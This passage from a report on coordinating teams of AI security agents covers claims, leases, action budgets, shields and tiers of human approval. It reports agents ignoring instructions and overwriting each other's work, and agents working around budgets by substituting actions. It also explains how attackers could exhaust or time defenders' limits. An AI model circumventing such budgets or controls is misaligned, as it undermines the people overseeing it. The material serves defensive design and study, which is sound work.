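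However, investigators found all of these explanations after the failure, when they knew where to look. There is far more to check beforehand. Twenty defenders with ten possible actions each have 19,000 pairs of actions by different defenders, and more than a million combinations of three. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul expected unwanted emergent behaviour to become more common as software grows and spreads, because it is hard to predict from the components. Finding one fault may not be enough either. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* points out that Amazon's DNS error was only the trigger of the day-long outage.

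Adaptive agents create a different problem, because they can change after the analysis is finished. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), teams that learn how to collaborate can settle into different patterns depending on their training data and on chance. KEEP's scores in CAGE Challenge 4 also varied widely between training runs. Even without being retrained, the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment invented a retry rule that overwhelmed the system.

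An attacker can then look for conditions that the analysis left out. The three defenders in the stability example are stable, with a multiplier of −0.8. If a disturbance steadily pushes the traffic up by 10 units a round, the error settles at 10/1.8, or about 6. But if an attacker alternates between pushing up by 10 and down by 10, in time with the defenders' corrections, the error swings by 10/0.2, or 50 units, in each direction. Pushes of the same size then have nine times the effect, because the defenders' own corrections produce most of each swing.

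Something similar may be possible with real equipment. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) reports that the power demand of data centres shared by many customers can oscillate in normal operation, and that an attacker who rents computers there can cause the same oscillation on purpose. The oscillations can interact with power grid controllers and grow. Assessors will miss this risk if they look only at how much power a data centre can draw and not at how its workload behaves.

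Adaptive teams can still be analysed despite these arguments, because an agent that can reason in unlimited ways may still have limited powers. Suppose nobody can say what fraction of an error each of four learning agents will correct, but the system caps each agent's fraction at 0.4. *Nk* then cannot exceed 1.6, so if their readings are up to date, the agents cannot make the error grow by overcorrecting, whatever they have learned. They might still do nothing useful, or fail in a way unrelated to this quantity. But the guarantee holds after retraining, and it holds even if an attacker takes over the agents' reasoning, as long as the attacker does not also control the limit.

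The first position is therefore right about mechanisms, most of which engineers can find if they have access to every defender's rules or can limit its powers. The second is right about frequencies, because a failure rate measured in tests is a reliable guide only if future conditions resemble the tests, and an attacker has every reason to make them different. Amazon's failure came from an unlucky order of events that a million test runs might miss, but an attacker who can slow one program down at will could cause such a sequence deliberately. A model checker can sometimes establish that a sequence is possible, which is more useful to know against such an attacker than that it is rare.

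## Ways to limit the harm a team of defenders can do

Even if engineers cannot predict how often a team will fail, they can restrict how its members interfere with one another and how much they change in total. Most of the methods come from databases, computer networks and control engineering, and several are decades old. They are harder to apply to language-model agents, because these agents may think for minutes before acting and do not always follow a procedure.

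### Claims and leases

A claim is an entry in a shared register that records which defender is dealing with something. In the web shop, the security agent would claim server 7 before isolating it, and the availability agent would check the register before rebuilding a silent server. The availability agent would then know that the security agent had disconnected the server on purpose, which it could not work out from its own readings. If the register accepts only one claim per server and every defender respects it, no two defenders can work on the same server at once.

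Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen Claude agents that claimed programming tasks by writing a small file for each. If two agents chose the same task, the system made the second pick another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate faults to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was in effect one enormous task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had to find a way to split the job before the extra agents were useful. A security incident may be just as hard to split if one intruder has reached many machines.

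A defender can also crash while it holds a claim, which would leave server 7 offline with no other agent working on it. The usual solution is a lease, a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. A ten-minute lease can leave the server unattended for up to ten minutes after a crash, but a one-minute lease may expire while an LLM agent is still reading the logs.

LLM agents are bad at managing claims themselves. At the software company Cursor, agents held their locks (exclusive claims) too long or forgot to release them. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A second account from Cursor says that more prompting did not help. So a program outside the model should take and release the claims.

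Even well-managed locks slow defenders down. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents on ten workloads in which they competed for the same resources. With strict locking, the agents finished only 4 per cent sooner than if they had worked one after another. They also deadlocked 0.81 times per trial. In a deadlock, for example, one defender holds server 7 and waits for the firewall while another holds the firewall and waits for server 7. Such deadlocks cannot occur if every defender claims resources in the same fixed order, say always starting with the firewall.

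Claims prevent miscoordination but do not resolve conflicts between agents' orders. When the security agent's lease on server 7 ends, the availability agent still has orders to reconnect the server. The owner has to decide in advance which order takes priority, for example by ruling that nobody may restore an isolated server until someone has checked the stored copy.

### Numbered plans, checked at every write

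A lease does not stop a program that stalls until the lease expires and then carries on after another program has taken over (Kleppmann, 2016). Checking the lease just before writing does not prevent this, because the program may stall between the check and the write. Late delivery of a message over the network can cause the same problem, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

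The remedy is to number the plans in increasing order and have the receiving system, such as a firewall that takes plans from two defenders, check the number at every write.

1. A slow defender takes plan 100 and stalls.
2. A fast defender takes plan 140 and sends it. The firewall installs it and records the number 140.
3. The slow defender resumes and sends plan 100.
4. The firewall compares 100 with 140 and refuses the older plan.

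The firewall must compare plan numbers and install the plan in one uninterruptible step, or plan 140 could arrive after the comparison but before the installation. Amazon's slow Enactor made a similar comparison only once, before it started, and the result was out of date by the time the old plan went in. If the firewall checks at every write, the number of the installed plan can never fall, however long a defender stalls. A clean-up that deletes plan 100 is then harmless, because plan 100 cannot be in use.

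This guarantee holds only if every route to the firewall includes the check and one trusted source issues the numbers. An attacker who could submit a plan numbered 1,000,000 would lock out the genuine plans that followed, because their numbers would be lower. The check stops only late plans, so the firewall will still install a new plan that rests on a false alarm.

*S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry without any check. Some of their work silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

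Safety checks must cover more than the object an agent writes to. Lyu and colleagues measured a case on a live cluster of cloud services in which one agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software, and another had to make a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed three faulty services. The second then read the faulty version and built its copy from it, and the first repaired only the three services on its list. The agents never wrote to the same object, and both reported success, but the faulty copy remained, ready to receive customers at the next release.

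A stricter check gives a version number to everything an agent reads, including lists, and rejects the agent's write if any of those versions has changed. Creating the test copy would have changed the list of services, so the system would have rejected the first agent's repairs. That agent would have found four faulty services when it looked again.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built such a check for agents that write software together. After refusing an agent, the system briefly reserves the file for it, so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams under this check passed an average of 82.5 per cent of each project's tests. Teams whose members worked on separate copies and merged them afterwards passed 63.8 per cent, and a single agent passed 66.4 per cent. Teams told to keep to their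 own files passed only 65.4 per cent, because agents often ignored the instruction and overwrote each other's work.

Agents that start again after a conflict repeat work. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, agents that did this after every conflict used 83 per cent more tokens than agents working in turn, and took slightly longer. Lyu and colleagues' own system tells an agent what has changed and lets it redo only the affected steps. It ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn and used about 15 per cent more tokens. But its guarantee depends on the agent's judgement, and in 5 per cent of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered.

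*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which compared methods in 900 sessions with GPT-4o, recommends locks where wasted model work is a bigger problem than missed collaboration. For defenders, the reverse will often be true. If a slow agent holds the lock, nobody else can act against an intruder, which is worse than wasting a minute of computing.

### Collision detection and random waiting

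Some defenders share no register, perhaps because different vendors made them. *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes how early Ethernet solved a similar problem for computers sharing one cable. Each computer waits until the cable is quiet before it sends. If two start sending at the same time and garble each other's messages, both detect the collision, stop, and try again after a random delay.

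The range of possible delays grows with each collision. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a station waits either zero or one slot of 51.2 microseconds after the first collision, chosen at random. After the second it chooses from zero to three slots, then from zero to seven, and it gives up after 16 tries. Two stations therefore collide again with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third, so the chance that they collide on all three is 1/64.

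The delay has to be random because identical agents that reason in the same way will otherwise keep colliding. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that, without randomness, identical agents cannot reach the best result in a game that rewards them for choosing differently. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found the same problem in language models. With randomness switched off, agents that needed different targets all revised their choices in the same way after each collision and never completed an episode. Labelling one "Leader" and another "Follower" made no difference. Noticing the problem may not be enough either. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), a reasoning model often identified that its group was oscillating but still got stuck.

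A defender could apply the Ethernet method by checking a server's log for recent changes before acting, and by waiting a random time before trying again if something quickly undoes its work. But a collision on Ethernet only garbles messages and wastes microseconds, while two agents that restart a pair of mirrored servers at the same time take the service down. *A Gentle Wakeup Call* (2025) analyses random waiting when collisions are harmful and finds that a main difficulty is starting with a low enough chance of acting.

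Suppose ten defenders each act with the same probability in every one-second slot until one of them has acted.

| Chance that each defender acts in a slot | Average wait for the first action | Chance that the first action is a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 seconds | 41% |
| 1% | 10.5 seconds | 4.5% |

Cutting the collisions to about a ninth takes seven times as long.

The other drawback of random waiting is that it can give an intruder time. Intruders also undo defenders' work, and a defender that backs off whenever this happens responds to them more slowly. Random waiting therefore suits repairs and restarts, which can be delayed a little, better than it suits containment.

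### Damping oscillation

A defender with a single threshold can oscillate by itself, and a second, lower threshold for switching off can prevent this. Suppose a filter switches on when traffic exceeds 60,000 requests a minute, and removes 15,000 of them. At 65,000 it switches on, traffic falls to 50,000, the filter switches off, and traffic returns to 65,000. If the filter switches off only below 40,000, it stays on at 50,000. It then switches off once traffic before filtering falls below 55,000, which is too low to switch it on again.

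Separate thresholds work in a team if the gap between them is larger than the combined effect of everyone's actions. Suppose two defenders each have such a filter, and both switch on when traffic is at 65,000. Traffic falls to 35,000, which is below 40,000, so both switch off and the cycle returns. The gap of 20,000 was enough for one defender but not for two, whose combined effect is 30,000. With a wider gap, however, the filters may keep turning customers away after the danger has passed.

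Waiting periods between corrections help prevent the overcorrection that late readings cause. In the stability example, defenders that acted every round on readings three rounds old could together correct only about 45 per cent of an error before the swings grew. If they act only every fourth round, each reading includes the result of the previous correction and the limit returns to 200 per cent, but corrections are a quarter as frequent. The whole team must also follow the same schedule, because a defender that waits only after its own actions may still act before a teammate's correction shows up in its readings.

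If each defender makes a smaller correction, the team doesn't need to coordinate when its members act. Four defenders that each correct 20 per cent of the error together correct 80 per cent, so an error of 100 falls to 20, 4 and about 1 over three rounds. But if three of them fail, the survivor needs four rounds to bring the error down to 41, so an attacker can slow the team's recovery by disabling some of its members.

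### A budget for the whole team

Limiting what each defender can do does not limit what the team can do together. Suppose a company has 200 servers and 20 agents, and allows each agent to isolate at most 5 per cent of the servers, or ten. If the agents choose different servers, they can isolate all 200 without any agent exceeding its limit.

An action budget sets a single limit for the whole team. A defender uses one token to isolate a server and gets it back when it reconnects the server. If the company issues ten tokens in total, the team can never have more than ten servers isolated at once, even if all twenty agents make the same mistake. The cap on removals that AWS announced after its outage applies to each load balancer separately, so it doesn't set a single limit on the total.

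Dividing a budget of ten server isolations equally among twenty agents would give each agent half a server, so the agents have to draw tokens from a common pool, each good for one isolation. An agent that can't reach the pool can either stop isolating servers or ignore the limit. A compromise is to hand out some tokens in advance. Five agents might hold one each, with the other five tokens in the pool. Each of those five agents could then isolate one server even after losing contact, and the team still could not isolate more than ten.

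The right size for the removal budget depends on spare capacity. If *n* servers run at an average load *u* and the owner wants the rest to stay below a load *L*, the team can remove at most *n*(1 − *u*/*L*) of them. For 200 servers and a ceiling of 90 per cent, that is 44 servers when the load is 70 per cent, but only 4 when it is 88 per cent. A fixed budget of ten would be lower than necessary at 70 per cent load, but would allow the team to push the remaining servers past the ceiling at 88 per cent. In the web shop with ten servers at 92 per cent, removing any server takes the others past their limit, so the budget should be zero.

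A limit on how many servers can be offline would not have stopped the server 7 cycle, because only one server was ever offline. Stopping it would have required a second limit, on the number of actions per hour. A budget also covers only the programs that use it, so if health checkers can remove servers without a token, they can continue a cascade after the security agents have stopped.

### Different models and independent evidence

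An action budget limits the damage when several defenders make the same mistake. Preventing such shared mistakes requires defenders that err for different reasons, so the Gradient Institute recommends using a variety of models.

Suppose two models each wrongly flag 2 per cent of healthy servers, and a company isolates a server only if both flag it. If the models err independently, they will both flag 0.04 per cent of healthy servers. If the second repeats the first one's mistakes half the time, the figure is about 1 per cent, 25 times as high. Requiring agreement also leaves more infected servers connected. If each model independently detects 90 per cent of them, the company will isolate only 81 per cent.

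Different models' errors seem to be far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and makers differed. The study used test questions rather than security alerts, but models from two developers also shared an error in the perimeter game, where they mistook the same disguised drones for birds.

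Independent evidence may therefore be more useful than another model. Ten different models that read the same faulty list of malicious addresses will all be wrong about the same server. A record of which program contacted the address, and what it sent, can contradict the list, just as a track's speed can contradict the missile icon on a Patriot display. Agents built on different makers' models may also find it harder to understand one another's messages, which makes coordination harder.

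### Filters for learning agents

Nobody can read a learning agent's rules in advance, but a separate program, which researchers call a shield, can check each action before it takes effect. The shield contains a model of the system and a list of states to avoid. It permits an action only if the team will still be able to avoid those states, whatever happens next.

A shield for a team has to check the agents' actions in combination. Suppose each of the two mirrored servers in the QMIX example has its own agent, and restoring a server takes it offline for five time steps. Restoring either server is safe if the other is up. Two separate shields, each designed on the assumption that the other server is up, would permit both restorations, and the service would go down. A joint shield would permit one and delay the other. Joint shields are hard to scale, however, because five agents with ten actions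 each have 100,000 joint actions in every state.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling proved that designers can sometimes avoid this by giving each agent its own shield, which may rely on guarantees that the other agents' shields enforce. In two case studies, this cut the time to compute the shields from hours to seconds. For the mirrored servers, one shield could allow restorations to start only at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, and the other only at steps 5, 15, 25 and so on. Restorations would then never take both servers offline at once, and the agents would need only a common clock. However, an agent that had just missed its turn would have to wait up to ten steps to remove an intruder. An attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 could break into two more machines in that time.

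A control barrier function does a similar job for quantities that change by degrees. It is a number *h* that measures the distance from danger and is never negative while the system is safe. The filter permits only actions for which

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Since each value is at least a fixed fraction of the last, *h* can shrink but cannot go below zero. Suppose the company needs 140 of its 200 servers, so that *h* starts at 60, and γ is 0.2. The team may isolate 12 servers in the first round, 9 in the second, 7 in the third and 6 in the fourth. In effect this is an action budget that tightens as the reserve runs down. It assumes that nothing else removes servers, and an attacker who can crash them directly could still push *h* below zero.

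The largest tests come from robotics. In *GCBF+* (2025), Zhang, So and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a barrier function that keeps robots from colliding. They proved that one suitable function protects a team of any size, and tested the method with up to 1,024 simulated robots and a small swarm of real drones. The proof applies only if the learned function meets its conditions everywhere, but training checks those conditions only on examples. Defenders also have fewer quantities as clear as the distance between two drones. Spare capacity is one, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between a healthy network and a compromised one.

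### Rewards that make selfish improvement help the team

Another approach is to choose rewards so that agents pursuing their own scores also improve the team's. This draws on the theory of potential games, which Monderer and Shapley set out in 1996. A game has a potential if a single function Φ changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. Any such change that raises the agent's reward therefore raises Φ. With a finite number of possible actions, Φ cannot rise indefinitely, so agents that improve one at a time must eventually stop. The server 7 cycle could not happen under such rewards, because each switch raised the reward of the agent that made it, yet two switches returned the server to its starting state.

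One way to build such a game is to reward each agent with the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had done nothing. The subtracted part does not depend on what the agent does, so when the agent changes its action, its reward and the team's score change by the same amount. In the mirrored-server example, where the team gains 1 point if one server is restored and loses 10 if both are, an agent's reward for restoring is 1 if the other agent waits and −11 if the other also restores. The stable outcomes are the two in which exactly one agent restores its server.

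The guarantee is only that the agents will stop changing what they do, and they may stop at a poor result that no agent can improve by changing alone. It also holds only if they change one at a time. If both agents are waiting and both decide to restore at once, each loses 11 points, both go back to waiting, and the cycle can repeat. To escape it, they need to take turns or use random delays.

CAGE Challenge 4 is a rough test of the theory, because a game in which every agent gets the same team score is the simplest kind of potential game. The KEEP team's scores still varied widely between training runs. Its agents learned at the same time and saw only part of the network, so the guarantee for agents that adapt one at a time did not apply.

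### Rules enforced between agents

Somebody has to run shields and budgets, and when the defenders belong to different organisations, each has reason to ask whether the others' controls work. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested rules that every party enforces for itself. Each action is a signed entry in a record that all parties hold, and it takes effect only if the entry is valid under a fixed rule.

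One experiment tested rule enforcement in a simulated town where ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could work and vote, but could also steal, punch, intimidate each other and burn buildings. In eight runs under a strict rule against these crimes, the system refused 124 attempts and no crime occurred. One agent, which had been instructed to provoke conflict, made 109 of the attempts. Signing actions without enforcing any rule made no meaningful difference.

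Punishing agents after the event worked badly. In one study, agents committed more crimes with sanctions than without them. In a later study, where agents could report crimes from anywhere, the signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, while witnesses proved 42 per cent. Yet the typical sanctioned agent committed its next crime one hour of game time later. A security company should not assume that penalising agents for needless isolations will change their behaviour.

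The most relevant study divided the agents among three organisations. In half of the runs, the researchers programmed one of the organisations to cheat.

| Who checks the rules | Crimes | False reports that led to a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, honest | 0 | none made |
| One organisation, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation, one of them cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host did as well as the shared record, but with the record nobody had to know whether the host was honest. Such a record could enforce an agreed order of priority for the national agent and the hospital laboratory in the discussion of Cyber Shield, and prove who had issued each block. It would also prevent an intruder without a valid key from passing off an offer of truce as a colleague's, which was a problem in the Claude experiments.

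The study leaves the harder questions open. The zero follows almost directly from the design, because the strict rule removed four of the agents' 39 tools. A defender has to isolate some servers, and a fixed rule can be based on the number of isolations but not on whether a server is infected. In the shared system, an agent's proposed action also needed approval from all the other organisations. A hostile organisation could therefore block everyone else's defence by refusing, but the cheating organisation in the experiment never tried this. The agents had no way to attack the record itself. Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the protocol, and all three researchers designed its rule system, though they registered their studies in advance and published every run.

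### How an attacker can use the limits

All these limits slow the defence, and an attacker who knows them can exploit them. If the defenders are limited to ten isolations, an attacker could plant harmless files that match their detection rules on ten print servers, wait until the defenders have isolated all ten, and then attack the login server. An attacker could exploit a waiting period in a similar way, by triggering it with a small provocation and attacking before it ends. If the defenders isolate a server only when its suspicion score passes 80, an intruder can try to keep the score below that.

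Speed matters most against threats that spread. If an infection starts on one server and doubles every minute, it reaches eight servers after three minutes and sixteen after four. A budget of ten servers is therefore enough for a team that responds within three minutes, but too small for one that takes four.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents will exploit slowness without being told to. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), LLM agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma and began to take advantage of slow responses as delays grew. Metcalfe and Boggs had noted that an Ethernet station could take over the cable by refusing to lengthen its waits. Agents may also work around a budget, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues saw when one group used up its allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. Defensive agents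 could make the same kind of substitution if a budget covered isolations but not password resets.

The main reply is that a team without limits is also easy to exploit. The attacker who used up the budget with ten files could plant 200 instead, and an unlimited team would take the whole company offline. The budget limits the outage to 5 per cent of the servers. Which danger is greater depends on the owner. A shop may fear the outage more, while a laboratory with dangerous samples may prefer to have every server offline rather than let an attacker control one of them.

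Better-designed limits are also harder for an attacker to exploit. The company can reserve four of its ten tokens for its most important servers, so that print servers can never use them up. It can vary the length of waiting periods at random, which makes them harder to time. It can also make defenders wait before restoring a machine but not before isolating one. A provocation then never delays containment, though an attacker who wants disruption gains a longer outage. When the tokens run out, defenders can still take actions that don't require them, such as collecting logs, setting up decoys and slowing suspicious traffic, while a person decides whether to issue more.

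### Which actions need a person

That last reply depends on dividing actions into tiers of authority. Lazer and colleagues present a scale of five levels of autonomy for AI systems, from fixed responses to open-ended planning. For a defender, sorting the actions is more useful, because the same agent may both read a log and wipe a disk. A company might use tiers like these.

| Action | Who decides | If nobody answers |
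|---|---|---|
| Read logs, set up a decoy | The defender | The defender carries on |
| Isolate one server, suspend one account | The defender, within the team's budget | It stops at the budget and keeps watching |
| Block a service for everyone | The defender, with two independent kinds of evidence | The block expires after an hour |
| Wipe a disk, delete a backup | A person | Nothing happens |

The system that Lyu and colleagues built requires each tool to register an action that reverses its effect before it may change anything. This suggests a practical test for the boundary. A defender could act alone when such a reversal exists and otherwise ask a person. But reversing an action does not undo the harm it has already done. Reconnecting a server does not recover the sales lost while it was offline, and rebuilding it erases the evidence in its memory. Every step in the server 7 cycle was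 reversible, but customers were still harmed. Letting a team take reversible actions without approval is therefore safe only if the team also uses claims and a common budget.

An attacker can also overwhelm the person who reviews the defenders' requests. If twenty defenders each send six requests an hour, and each request takes two minutes to judge, they create four hours of work every hour. Grouping the requests by incident would help, provided the defenders can tell which alerts belong together.

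Tiers of authority fail altogether when an action is both irreversible and urgent, such as firing a Patriot missile. The Air Force required its own approval for every shot, which protected aircraft but weakened missile defence. No arrangement of authority removes that choice, so the owner has to decide beforehand whether the team should risk acting wrongly or acting too late.
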